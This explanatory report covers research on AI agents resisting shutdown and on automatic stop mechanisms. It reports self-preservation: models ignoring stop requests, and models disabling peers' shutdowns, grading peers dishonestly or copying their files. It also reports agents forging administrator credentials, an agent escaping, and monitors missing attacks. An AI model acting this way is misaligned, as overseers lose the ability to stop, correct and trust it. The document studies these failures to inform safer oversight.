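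Rates that range from zero to 97% show little about models in general. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for twelve of Palisade's models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also questions whether resistance by some models in some situations shows that future systems will resist when the outcome would be catastrophic. That doubt seems right, because a model's behaviour during a maths quiz can't reveal much about how it would behave when the stakes are that high. Palisade thought the models of July 2025 posed no significant threat, because they couldn't carry out long-term plans. This is less reassuring now that agents have kept up an attack on another company for days.

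### Re-runs with clearer instructions

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test with stricter scoring. A model was scored as complying only if its very next action triggered the shutdown. Looking around the computer first or trying to submit its answers early counted as a failure.

| Condition | Model | Runs | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advance warning | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,000 | 7% |
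| Warned and told to comply | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,000 | 84% |
| Told that shutdown comes before everything else | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,000 | 100% |
| Same, and told that a newer model will replace it | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,000 | 100% |
| Shutdown announced after the task is finished | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,000 | 100% |

The team also tried the last three conditions on o3 and o4-mini, with 500 runs per model in the final condition. Neither model tried to avoid the shutdown.

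Palisade had also told models that shutdown took priority, but this didn't eliminate the resistance. When Google DeepMind's team tried Palisade's wording in its own test, that wording worked less well than the team's own, though most people would take the two instructions to mean the same thing.

A commenter on Palisade's post suspected that the models were behaving as if a hidden grader were still scoring them, as in training on problems with checkable answers. The commenter reworded the instructions so that, once a shutdown was imminent, only the shutdown earned points. In 100 runs per model, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown, and codex-mini avoided it once. The commenter had refined the wording using o4-mini and codex-mini, so only the o3 result tests it on a model that wasn't used to develop it.

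BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* reports an independent replication that one person did in a week on a project programme. In 100 runs of Palisade's code, o4-mini resisted shutdown about 15% of the time, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's own 1,000 runs. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in 20. In another 100 runs, with wording modelled on Google DeepMind's, o4-mini never resisted.

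Zero failures in a test doesn't mean a failure rate of zero. After $n$ runs without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

at 95% confidence. For BlueDot's 100 runs that is 3%, and for Google DeepMind's 1,000 it is 0.3%, which would be 3,000 agents in a million. Google DeepMind's team doesn't claim that its wording would work everywhere either.

The team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a drive to survive. One critic replied in the comments that the models had still worked out that avoiding shutdown would help them finish their tasks, as Omohundro's argument predicts. On this view, the clearer instruction outweighed that reasoning without removing it. A team member answered that the results fitted a narrow version of the argument, in which a model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, but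 saw no evidence in them of a general tendency to stay running.

Even a tendency to resist shutdown only when a task is unfinished is a problem for someone trying to stop an agent, because agents nearly always have a task in progress. It is easier to fix than a general drive to avoid shutdown would be, since a few sentences in the agent's instructions may be enough. But each operator would have to include the right sentences, and Moltbook's agents had 17,000 owners.

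### Stop requests to the models of 2026

Most agents in use will get a stop request during ordinary work, not during a puzzle about shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) came closer to this by inserting stop requests into recordings of agents doing programming tasks. It used 50 recordings from each of three collections. Two were benchmarks, and the third, SWE-chat, contained sessions with real developers. The study tested seven models on each recording, using six wordings of the request at ten positions, for a total of 63,000 tests. The agent could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator.

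Agents failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one benchmark, 3.6% on the other and 1.4% in the developers' sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% throughout. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2. It is an open-weight model, so no provider can withdraw it.

Some agents confirmed the signature and carried on anyway, which accounted for 60.8% of the failures in the developers' sessions. Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its finished work was still "unsubmitted". In most of the benchmark failures, the agent just issued its next command without explicitly refusing. An operator who watched only for explicit refusals would miss these failures.

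The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without signatures, with 300 responses per model on each benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2, failures rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 23% for Fable 5. Some of the increase may be sensible caution, since anyone could have sent an unsigned message.

In another test, Biyani and colleagues hid stop requests in files that the agents read while working. The right response was to ignore them. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. Models that readily obeyed an unsigned request from their operator were often easy for a stranger to stop too. A signature lets an agent tell the operator's requests from a stranger's, but each signed request also included a short reminder, which may explain part of the improvement.

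The developers' sessions are among the more realistic settings anyone has used. Two AI judges estimated the probability that each transcript came from a test. Their estimates averaged 0.79 for these sessions, 0.81 for transcripts of genuine use, and about 0.95 and 0.98 for the two benchmarks. This suggests that the sessions are hard to recognise as tests, but the models under test might detect signs that the judges missed.

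The rates measure only whether an agent agrees to stop when asked. Many agents that ignored the request would still have stopped if their operator had killed the program or their provider had cut off the model. But an agent that persuaded its operator never to send the request would have scored as perfectly compliant.

### Models that protect other models

A shutdown may also depend on agents other than the one being shut down. Agents increasingly assign work to other agents, check that work and restart agents that fail, so an agent may carry out a shutdown or decide whether to recommend it.

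Yujin Potter and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested eight models in such a role in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026). *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up, describes the set-up. The model works for a fictional company and has a record of past games with a second agent, its "peer". The record gives the peer a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. In one scenario the model grades the peer's answers under a policy that shuts down any agent with a low average. The peer's answers are bad enough that honest grading would lead to its shutdown. In other scenarios the model can disable the shutdown mechanism or save the peer's files from deletion.

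All eight models protected the peer in some runs without being told to, and did so more often when the peer had been cooperative. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's files to safety in up to 97%. These are the most extreme results for particular models and conditions, so they aren't estimates of how often models in general behave this way.

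A drive to finish the task can't easily explain these results, because doing the task properly would have shut the peer down. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompts didn't stress completing tasks. The standard prompt in the follow-up did tell models to keep working until the task was done, which should have made them less likely to protect the peer. It also told them they didn't need permission to complete the task, which may have encouraged them to go beyond their instructions.

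The follow-up included a version without this text. Another version replaced the peer's files with a customer database, to test whether models were protecting a peer or just avoiding the loss of something valuable. The researchers also reproduced peer-preservation in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two programs that developers use to run agents, so the behaviour doesn't depend on the original laboratory software.

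Duke University's *Im sorry Hal I cant say that* (2026) says the researchers don't take the behaviour as a sign of friendship or sentience. Models may have picked up patterns of loyalty from human writing, or their training against causing harm may have led them to treat deleting another AI as harmful.

The presence of a peer can also change how a model responds to its own shutdown. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* compared four models' responses with and without a peer involved. With a peer, self-preserving behaviour rose from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. The effect wasn't universal, since the study also found a pattern of full compliance among the four models. But a test of Gemini 3 Flash alone would have suggested that it almost always accepts shutdown. Tests of single agents may therefore be a poor guide to how the same agents behave in a group.

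### Seventeen models in groups

*Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems* (Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff, September 2026) is the broadest test of groups of agents so far, covering 17 models. According to Financial Express, agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% in control experiments. They interfered more often when the shutdown was harder to reverse and when more agents were present. Explicitly banning interference made it less common but didn't eliminate it.

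The agents were only supposed to explore their surroundings and had no task that a shutdown would interrupt, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), which draws on a report by the German news site Golem. They interfered less often when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger, and much less often when the surroundings presented shutdown as routine. Giving them an unrelated task almost eliminated the interference.

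That last finding suggests that 38.3% is far too high an estimate for most working agents, since they usually have another task to do. But interference rose again when the agents' own task triggered the shutdown. Agents that manage or switch off other agents have tasks of this kind, so the study is more worrying for the agents that would have to carry out a stop.

A larger group of agents could block more shutdowns without any member becoming more loyal, because more agents would have a chance to interfere. This may partly explain the reported effect of group size. Suppose each control run had one agent that could interfere, and a run with several agents counted as sabotage if any of them did. If each agent interfered independently 8.4% of the time, at least one would do so in 35.5% of runs with five agents and 40.9% of runs with six, close to the reported 38.3%. The press accounts don't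 give the number of runs or describe the controls in enough detail to check these assumptions. The number of agents alone also wouldn't explain why they interfered less on behalf of strangers.

### What each explanation predicts

Researchers have offered four main explanations for these results, and each makes different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
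|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting instructions | Resistance ends once shutdown clearly comes first | The re-runs by Google DeepMind and BlueDot | Some agents interfered despite an explicit ban and with no task to finish |
| Drive to finish the task | Resistance depends on unfinished work | Models complied once their work was done | Models protected peers at the expense of their task |
| Role-play | Resistance rises with a dramatic story and falls when shutdown looks routine | Routine surroundings reduced interference | Some agents ignored stop requests in recordings of ordinary programming work |
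| Self-preservation | Resistance rises when a shutdown is permanent, even if nothing is left to finish | Palisade's models resisted more when told they would never run again | Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its replacement in all 1,000 runs |

The drive to finish the task is probably the main reason a single agent resists being stopped. In all three collections that Biyani and colleagues used, agents ignored a stop request least often when it said that their task had been cancelled, which left them nothing to finish. On the developers' sessions, they ignored this request 0.3% of the time, compared with 2.7% for a plain request to stop. Some agents received a message that told them to stop and warned that they had nearly used up their budget, and they took the warning as a reason to hurry.

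Role-play and self-preservation are hard to separate, because a model acting out a survival story would also resist more when told that it will never run again. Signs that models suspected a test don't show which one explains the resistance. In 89% of the runs where Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply despite a warning, the model considered in its written reasoning whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. Yet Schlatter and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which models showed more self-preserving behaviour when they wrote that they believed the situation was real. A model only playing a part might be expected to show less.

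A model's own account of its motives is weak evidence too. Some of the models Palisade tested said they were following an instruction to override the shutdown, when they had been told to allow it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two other studies and similarly concludes that such evidence can't yet distinguish self-preservation from simpler reactions to the way a scenario is built. In one study, 16 models faced crises in which only a harmful action could preserve their goal, so the models that chose it may have been solving the problem they were given. The review adds that neither study tested for slower strategies, such as hiding abilities or gathering resources.

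The reason a model resists shutdown matters more to an operator choosing a remedy than to one who needs to stop an agent now. Clearer instructions should help if the model is confused, and cancelling the task should help if it is trying to finish it. Neither would reliably work on a model that valued its own survival, or that of its peers, more than its instructions.

### When a stop has to pass through agents

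Take a million agents under several layers of managing agents, each of which has to pass on the order to stop. If each layer independently fails to relay the order 1% of the time, three layers leave about

$$1{,}000{,}000\times(1-0.99^3)\approx 29{,}700$$

agents running. They would be in large blocks, since everything below a manager that doesn't pass on the order keeps going. Like monitors, managers that are copies of one model may also fail together.

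The risk is greater still when many agents share access to the switch. If 1,000 agents can each alter the mechanism, and each has an independent 0.3% chance of doing so, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. Making each agent ten times less likely to alter it would still leave a 26% chance. Keeping the mechanism where no agent can alter it removes this risk, however reliable the agents are.

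An operator can also bypass the managers and stop every agent directly or through the provider, but only once somebody knows there is a reason to. At Anthropic, finding that out already depends largely on automated reviewers. If a reviewer gave another agent a passing grade to protect it, as some models did in Potter's experiments, nobody would order the stop. Those experiments used a fictional company and an invented history of trust between the agents, so the rates at which models protected each other can't be applied to Anthropic's reviewers.

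## Stops that need no human reaction

People won't order a stop if they don't know there is a problem. But they can decide beforehand what should trigger a stop and have a machine carry it out, much as a fuse cuts the current whether or not anyone is home. People still choose the rule, but they do so when they have time to think, and the machine applies it as fast as the agents act.

### Limits, breakers and permissions that run out

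The simplest rule limits what an agent may spend or how often it may act. A company that gives each of 10,000 agents a budget of 20 dollars a day can't lose more than 200,000 dollars a day through their spending, even if nobody watches them or judges whether they are misbehaving. But a limit that suits one agent may be far too loose for 10,000, so the company also needs a limit on the total. Agents can also get round their individual budgets by handing work to others. In July, the agent that founded the main message board did this when its budget ran short.

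A circuit breaker stops activity when a measured signal passes a threshold. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports that Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular favours routing agents through a gateway that can detect unusual behaviour. His examples are sudden jumps in how often agents call other programs, unusually large downloads, and repeated permission denials. An operator can connect any of these signals to a switch and measure them both for each agent and across a whole fleet.

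An agent with an expiring permission stops unless somebody renews it. Sherlock recommends credentials with a time limit, so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". The OpenClaw agent that sends fraudulent emails while its owner is on holiday would have had to stop within a day if the owner had given it access to the email account for only one day at a time.

An operator can treat alarms the same way, so that an alarm pauses the agents unless someone clears it in time. If the person on duty is asleep or can't decide, the agents stop.

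### What it costs to keep renewing

Suppose an agent takes $r$ actions a minute and its permission lasts $T$ minutes. If it goes wrong and nobody notices, it can take at most $rT$ more actions before the permission lapses, or $rT/2$ on average if the trouble starts at a random moment. If renewing one permission takes a person $m$ minutes, renewing them around the clock for $N$ agents takes

$$\frac{1440\,N\,m}{T}$$

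minutes of human time a day. The table applies this to 10,000 agents that each take 1,000 actions a day, with one minute per renewal and people who work eight hours.

| Permission lasts | Most actions by one unnoticed agent | Most actions if all 10,000 go wrong | Renewals a day | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3 or 4 | 35,000 | 2,880,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 hour | 42 | 417,000 | 240,000 | 500 |
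| 8 hours | 333 | 3.3 million | 30,000 | 63 |
| 1 day | 1,000 | 10 million | 10,000 | 21 |

Halving the length of the permission halves what an unnoticed agent can do but doubles the work of renewing it. Renewing agents in groups of 100 would cut the staff needed for hourly renewal from 500 to five, but each agent would then get about half a second of attention.

The limit of $rT$ also assumes that the person refuses to renew an agent that is misbehaving. If the person spots the trouble with probability $q$ at each renewal, the agent runs for an average of

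$$T\left(\frac{1}{q}-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

minutes before it loses its permission. With hourly renewal and a perfect reviewer, that is half an hour. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of problems, as Anthropic's testers did at the approval prompt, it is almost seven hours. Expiring permissions therefore give good protection when the overseer is absent, but much less when the overseer renews without looking.

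A machine could handle renewals, for example by approving one whenever an agent's spending looks normal. This takes almost no human time, but the protection is only as good as the machine's test.

Agents must not be able to renew their own access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents gained administrator rights in June through a flaw in how the shared server refreshed its access tokens. On 13 July they obtained the rebuilt server's signing key and forged administrator credentials. A short expiry time would have done little to stop agents that could issue their own credentials.

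### The five-second pause of May 2010

Stock exchanges have the most experience with fast programs that react to each other. The best-known failure is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which staff at the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, examined in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

At 2:32 that afternoon, a fund manager's program began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, first bought the contracts, then began selling them too. That raised the trading volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, according to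 the regulators' report as quoted by Mother Jones (2010).

Then the price fell by 12.75 points in about half a second, according to CME Group, which runs the exchange. The gap between buyers' and sellers' prices widened to 26 times its usual size. This set off an automatic check called Stop Logic, which paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trade could go through (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose by more than 40 points.

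No person could have reacted to a fall that took half a second. The exchange halted the market in which all the programs traded, so it didn't have to work out which one was at fault. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, by which time the market was rising, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. An operator whose agents all pass through one gateway could similarly pause the gateway first and look for the faulty agent afterwards.

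The pause probably helped, because prices recovered so soon after it. But one event can't prove that, and prices that have dropped so far in seconds might have bounced back anyway. The pause covered only one market. Schapiro (2010), who chaired the SEC, told the Senate that the Dow Jones share index lost 573 points in the five minutes after 2:42, so shares were still falling after the futures had turned. Breakers for the whole stock market existed, but none tripped that day.

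### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened two years later, when people at a broker tried to find a fault before stopping the machine.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 and later disconnected from the counter that tracked when an order was complete. On 1 August, customers' orders reactivated the function. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 orders into more than four million trades. The company lost over 460 million dollars, or about 10 million a minute.

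Senior staff at Knight saw unusually large positions building up when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly find the source, and the system stayed connected while technicians looked for the fault. One attempted repair removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which reactivated the old function on those servers as well. An internal system had sent 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

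Knight already had a suitable limit. The account that collected the unwanted shares was supposed to hold no more than 2 million dollars' worth, but Knight hadn't connected this limit to any system that could block orders. Its main risk screen didn't display the limits either, so the people monitoring it had to remember them. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about 6.65 billion dollars, an average of nearly 2.5 million for every second of the 45 minutes. At that rate, an automatic stop at 2 million would have tripped within the first second. A limit a hundred times higher, set to avoid false alarms, would have tripped in under a minute and a half.

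The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, already required a stop of this kind. It obliges brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits. Knight had reviewed its own systems and concluded that it complied. In that review it mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without examining what would happen if the order system itself malfunctioned. Knight later paid 12 million dollars to settle the regulator's first case under the rule, as the SEC (2013) announced. A law that requires AI companies to have a shutdown mechanism could fail in the same way if the companies only list the mechanisms they have.

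### Selling before the gate closes

After the flash crash, regulators extended automatic pauses to individual shares. In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that halts trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves by 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The halt applies on every US exchange at once, so sellers can't move to another one.

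Halts can also speed up a fall in prices. A trader who wants to sell and expects a halt soon has a reason to sell now. If many traders reason this way, their selling brings on the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

In January 2016, China introduced circuit breakers for its whole stock market. A 5% move in the main index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. Prices fell through both limits on 4 January, the first day of trading under the new rules, and again on 7 January, within half an hour of the opening. The regulator suspended the breakers that evening. It blamed part of the fall on a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt. Investors were already nervous, so nobody can say how far prices would have dropped without the breakers.

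The two limits were close together, and the second locked sellers in overnight. A five-second pause gives people much less reason to rush. For AI agents, this suggests making the first automatic stop short and following it with a longer one only if the trouble persists.

Agents might also rush if they can see a limit coming. In the experiments with stop requests, some agents took the news that their budget was nearly gone as a reason to hurry. An operator could hide the limit from them, but agents that can't see it are more likely to be in the middle of something when they reach it.

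### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

Since its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI has moved towards stops that need less human judgement. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new alarms that use small detectors to inspect a model's internal activity at every word or word fragment it produces. The detectors pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine what the agent did and what it wrote in its reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of concern.

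If the system finds that an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

On 19 July, OpenAI took more than five and a half hours to get from an alert to the first stop. The new rule cuts that to 30 minutes. On 27 June, staff understood the alarm fairly well and let the run continue. Under the new rule, they couldn't have done so just because the trouble seemed tolerable. But the rule would have applied only if the system had classed the alert as one of the most severe, and an alert about a message board might not have qualified.

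The alert and the responders could each take up to half an hour, or an hour in total. At the average rate that Hugging Face recorded on 11 July, the agents would have taken about 320 actions in an hour.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the result is little evidence of how they would handle a different kind of problem. The monitors also rely partly on the reasoning that models write out, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it from Anthropic, which found that this reasoning isn't always an accurate guide to a model's aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company had designed its training to make models less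 likely to hide their intentions in their written reasoning.

All this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers, so monitoring 10,000 agents would take about as much as running another 2,000.

#### Control Room

In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that brings its research closer to the company's goal of fully automatic shutdowns in severe cases. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* explains that every research job has its own number. Before a server runs a model for a job, it checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Once someone has stopped the job, Control Room blocks the request. The job's own code may keep running, but it gets nothing more from the model, so the stop doesn't depend on the job shutting itself down, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky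 AI Research* points out.

A stop takes up to 35 seconds because the servers store each answer for a short time instead of checking again for every request. In effect, Control Room gives every job a permission that expires within 35 seconds, and a machine renews it. If 10,000 agents each ran as a separate job, they would need about 25 million renewals a day, more than any staff could handle.

The news site The Register asked how much damage a rogue agent could do in 35 seconds, according to CNews' *Создан «стоп-кран» для ChatGPT на случай его выхода из-под контроля* (2026). At 1,000 actions a day each, 10,000 agents would take about 4,000 actions in that time and about 417,000 in the hour that the alarm procedure allows. OpenAI therefore has more to gain from faster alarms and decisions than from cutting the 35 seconds to zero.

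The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a second model monitors each advanced model in training and can trigger OpenAI's Control Room system to stop it without waiting for a person. OpenAI says such a monitor detected the September escape, in which an agent contacted an outside chatbot. Training resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet.

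Control Room would also have helped in July, when responders took ten days to find the last version of the model, because nobody needs to find a copy that can't run without permission. This works only for copies on servers that require this permission, and OpenAI says it continually checks for models running outside the system. CIOL notes that the company has published no independent tests, and no figures on how often it has used Control Room or how many of those stops were false alarms.

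### Testing whether a team really stops

Knight's unused limit is a good reason to test an automatic stop before relying on it. The stand-down drill that Homeland Security News Wire recommends would work for this if the operator triggered the automatic stop instead of ordering the agents to stop. The operator could push a harmless test agent over its spending limit, or let a batch of permissions lapse without warning, and record when the last agent stopped acting.

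During a drill, the agents' replies matter less than what they can still do. According to Homeland Security News Wire, the harness, the software that connects a model to files, accounts and tools, determines which actions an agent can take. An agent may agree to stop while it still has working access to everything the harness connects, or argue when it has no access at all.

A drill with 10,000 agents tests any switch they share only once. If an operator runs a drill every month for a year and the switch works each time, the chance that it fails on a given occasion could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Drills are better at finding agents that the operator forgot to connect, because each agent counts as a separate test.

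Regular drills might also make agents less likely to interfere with a shutdown. In the experiments with groups of 17 models, agents interfered much less often when their surroundings made the shutdown look routine. Nobody seems to have tested whether frequent drills have the same effect on deployed agents.

Drills carry risks too. One weekend in October 2011, Knight ran a disaster recovery drill using made-up data. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using that data to quote prices in the live market, and the company lost nearly $7.5 million.

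### The case against stopping by rule

#### Nobody can foresee every trigger

Someone has to think of an automatic stop's trigger before the trouble happens. After its weekend test went wrong, Knight added safeguards against that particular mistake, but they didn't help ten months later. AI monitors have a similar weakness. Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times against each of 40 simulated attacks, and Axios reports that it never caught 20 of them and caught only eight every time. If the misses had been random, with even a 20% chance of catching each attack on each run, only about four of the 40 would have escaped all ten times. The monitoring evidently couldn't detect some kinds of attack, however often it ran.

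This is a good argument against relying on alarms alone, but it is weaker against limits and expiring permissions. The person who set Knight's $2 million limit didn't need to know about the old code on the eighth server. A budget caps losses from causes nobody has thought of, provided the loss shows up in what the budget measures. An agent that copies a file of passwords spends almost nothing and needs only one action, so the only rule that helps is one that keeps it away from the file.

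#### False trips are expensive

Suppose that pausing a fleet costs 10,000 dollars a minute and that a real problem would cause 10 million dollars of damage. A one-minute pause is worth the cost if more than one alarm in 1,000 is real. A day-long pause would cost 14.4 million dollars, so it wouldn't be worth it even if the problem were certain. A short pause can therefore have a sensitive trigger, and people can use it to gather the better evidence that a longer pause needs.

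The calculation leaves out how people react to 999 false trips. They may well switch the breaker off.

#### A sudden halt can spread the damage

In 2010 the CFTC and SEC concluded that the pauses trading firms had built into their own programs, though safe for each firm, had made the market as a whole less safe. Each firm set its own triggers and had good reason to stop trading when prices looked wrong. One firm's withdrawal hardly matters, but when many withdraw together, few buyers are left and prices fall further.

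Agents that depend on one another could fail in much the same way. If an agent that approves deliveries stops, the agents waiting for its approval may pile up requests until their own breakers trip. The servers are also designed to refuse every request while Control Room is broken. This is sensible for research, where a halt mainly wastes time. In a hospital it could be dangerous, and an attacker could shut down the hospital's agents just by breaking the switch.

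Some halts do less damage than others. The exchange's pause stopped everyone at the same moment and let traders withdraw their orders before trading resumed. An operator could copy this by letting paused agents read, plan and cancel, but not pay, send or delete. An agent halfway through moving a set of records may also need to finish or undo that step before it pauses.

#### The person who sets the rule may be out of the loop

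Someone who set a spending limit last spring and hasn't looked since is not approving the agent's actions and is barely monitoring them. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the EU AI Act's approach to oversight poorly suits systems meant to run largely without people, and automatic stops would let operators reduce human involvement even further.

Still, a good rule may give people more control than a tired reviewer does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires a system to respond to the reasons of the people responsible for it. A properly connected limit of 2 million dollars makes the system respond to its owner's wish not to go bankrupt, even while the owner is asleep. But the system responds only to the reasons someone put into the rule. The seller in the flash crash had apparently made only one other sale of that size, according to the blog post *Causes of the May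 6th “flash crash”*. People carried out part of the earlier sale by hand, and it took five hours. On 6 May the program finished in 20 minutes. The manager could have given the program a minimum price or set it to check back partway through, but did neither.

People can also decide after the stop whether to restart the agents. If a pause lasts until a person ends it, that person can take a day to decide while the agents stay idle. The person will face the same pressure to restart that OpenAI's responders faced in early July, when they rebuilt the server and resumed the tests within days.
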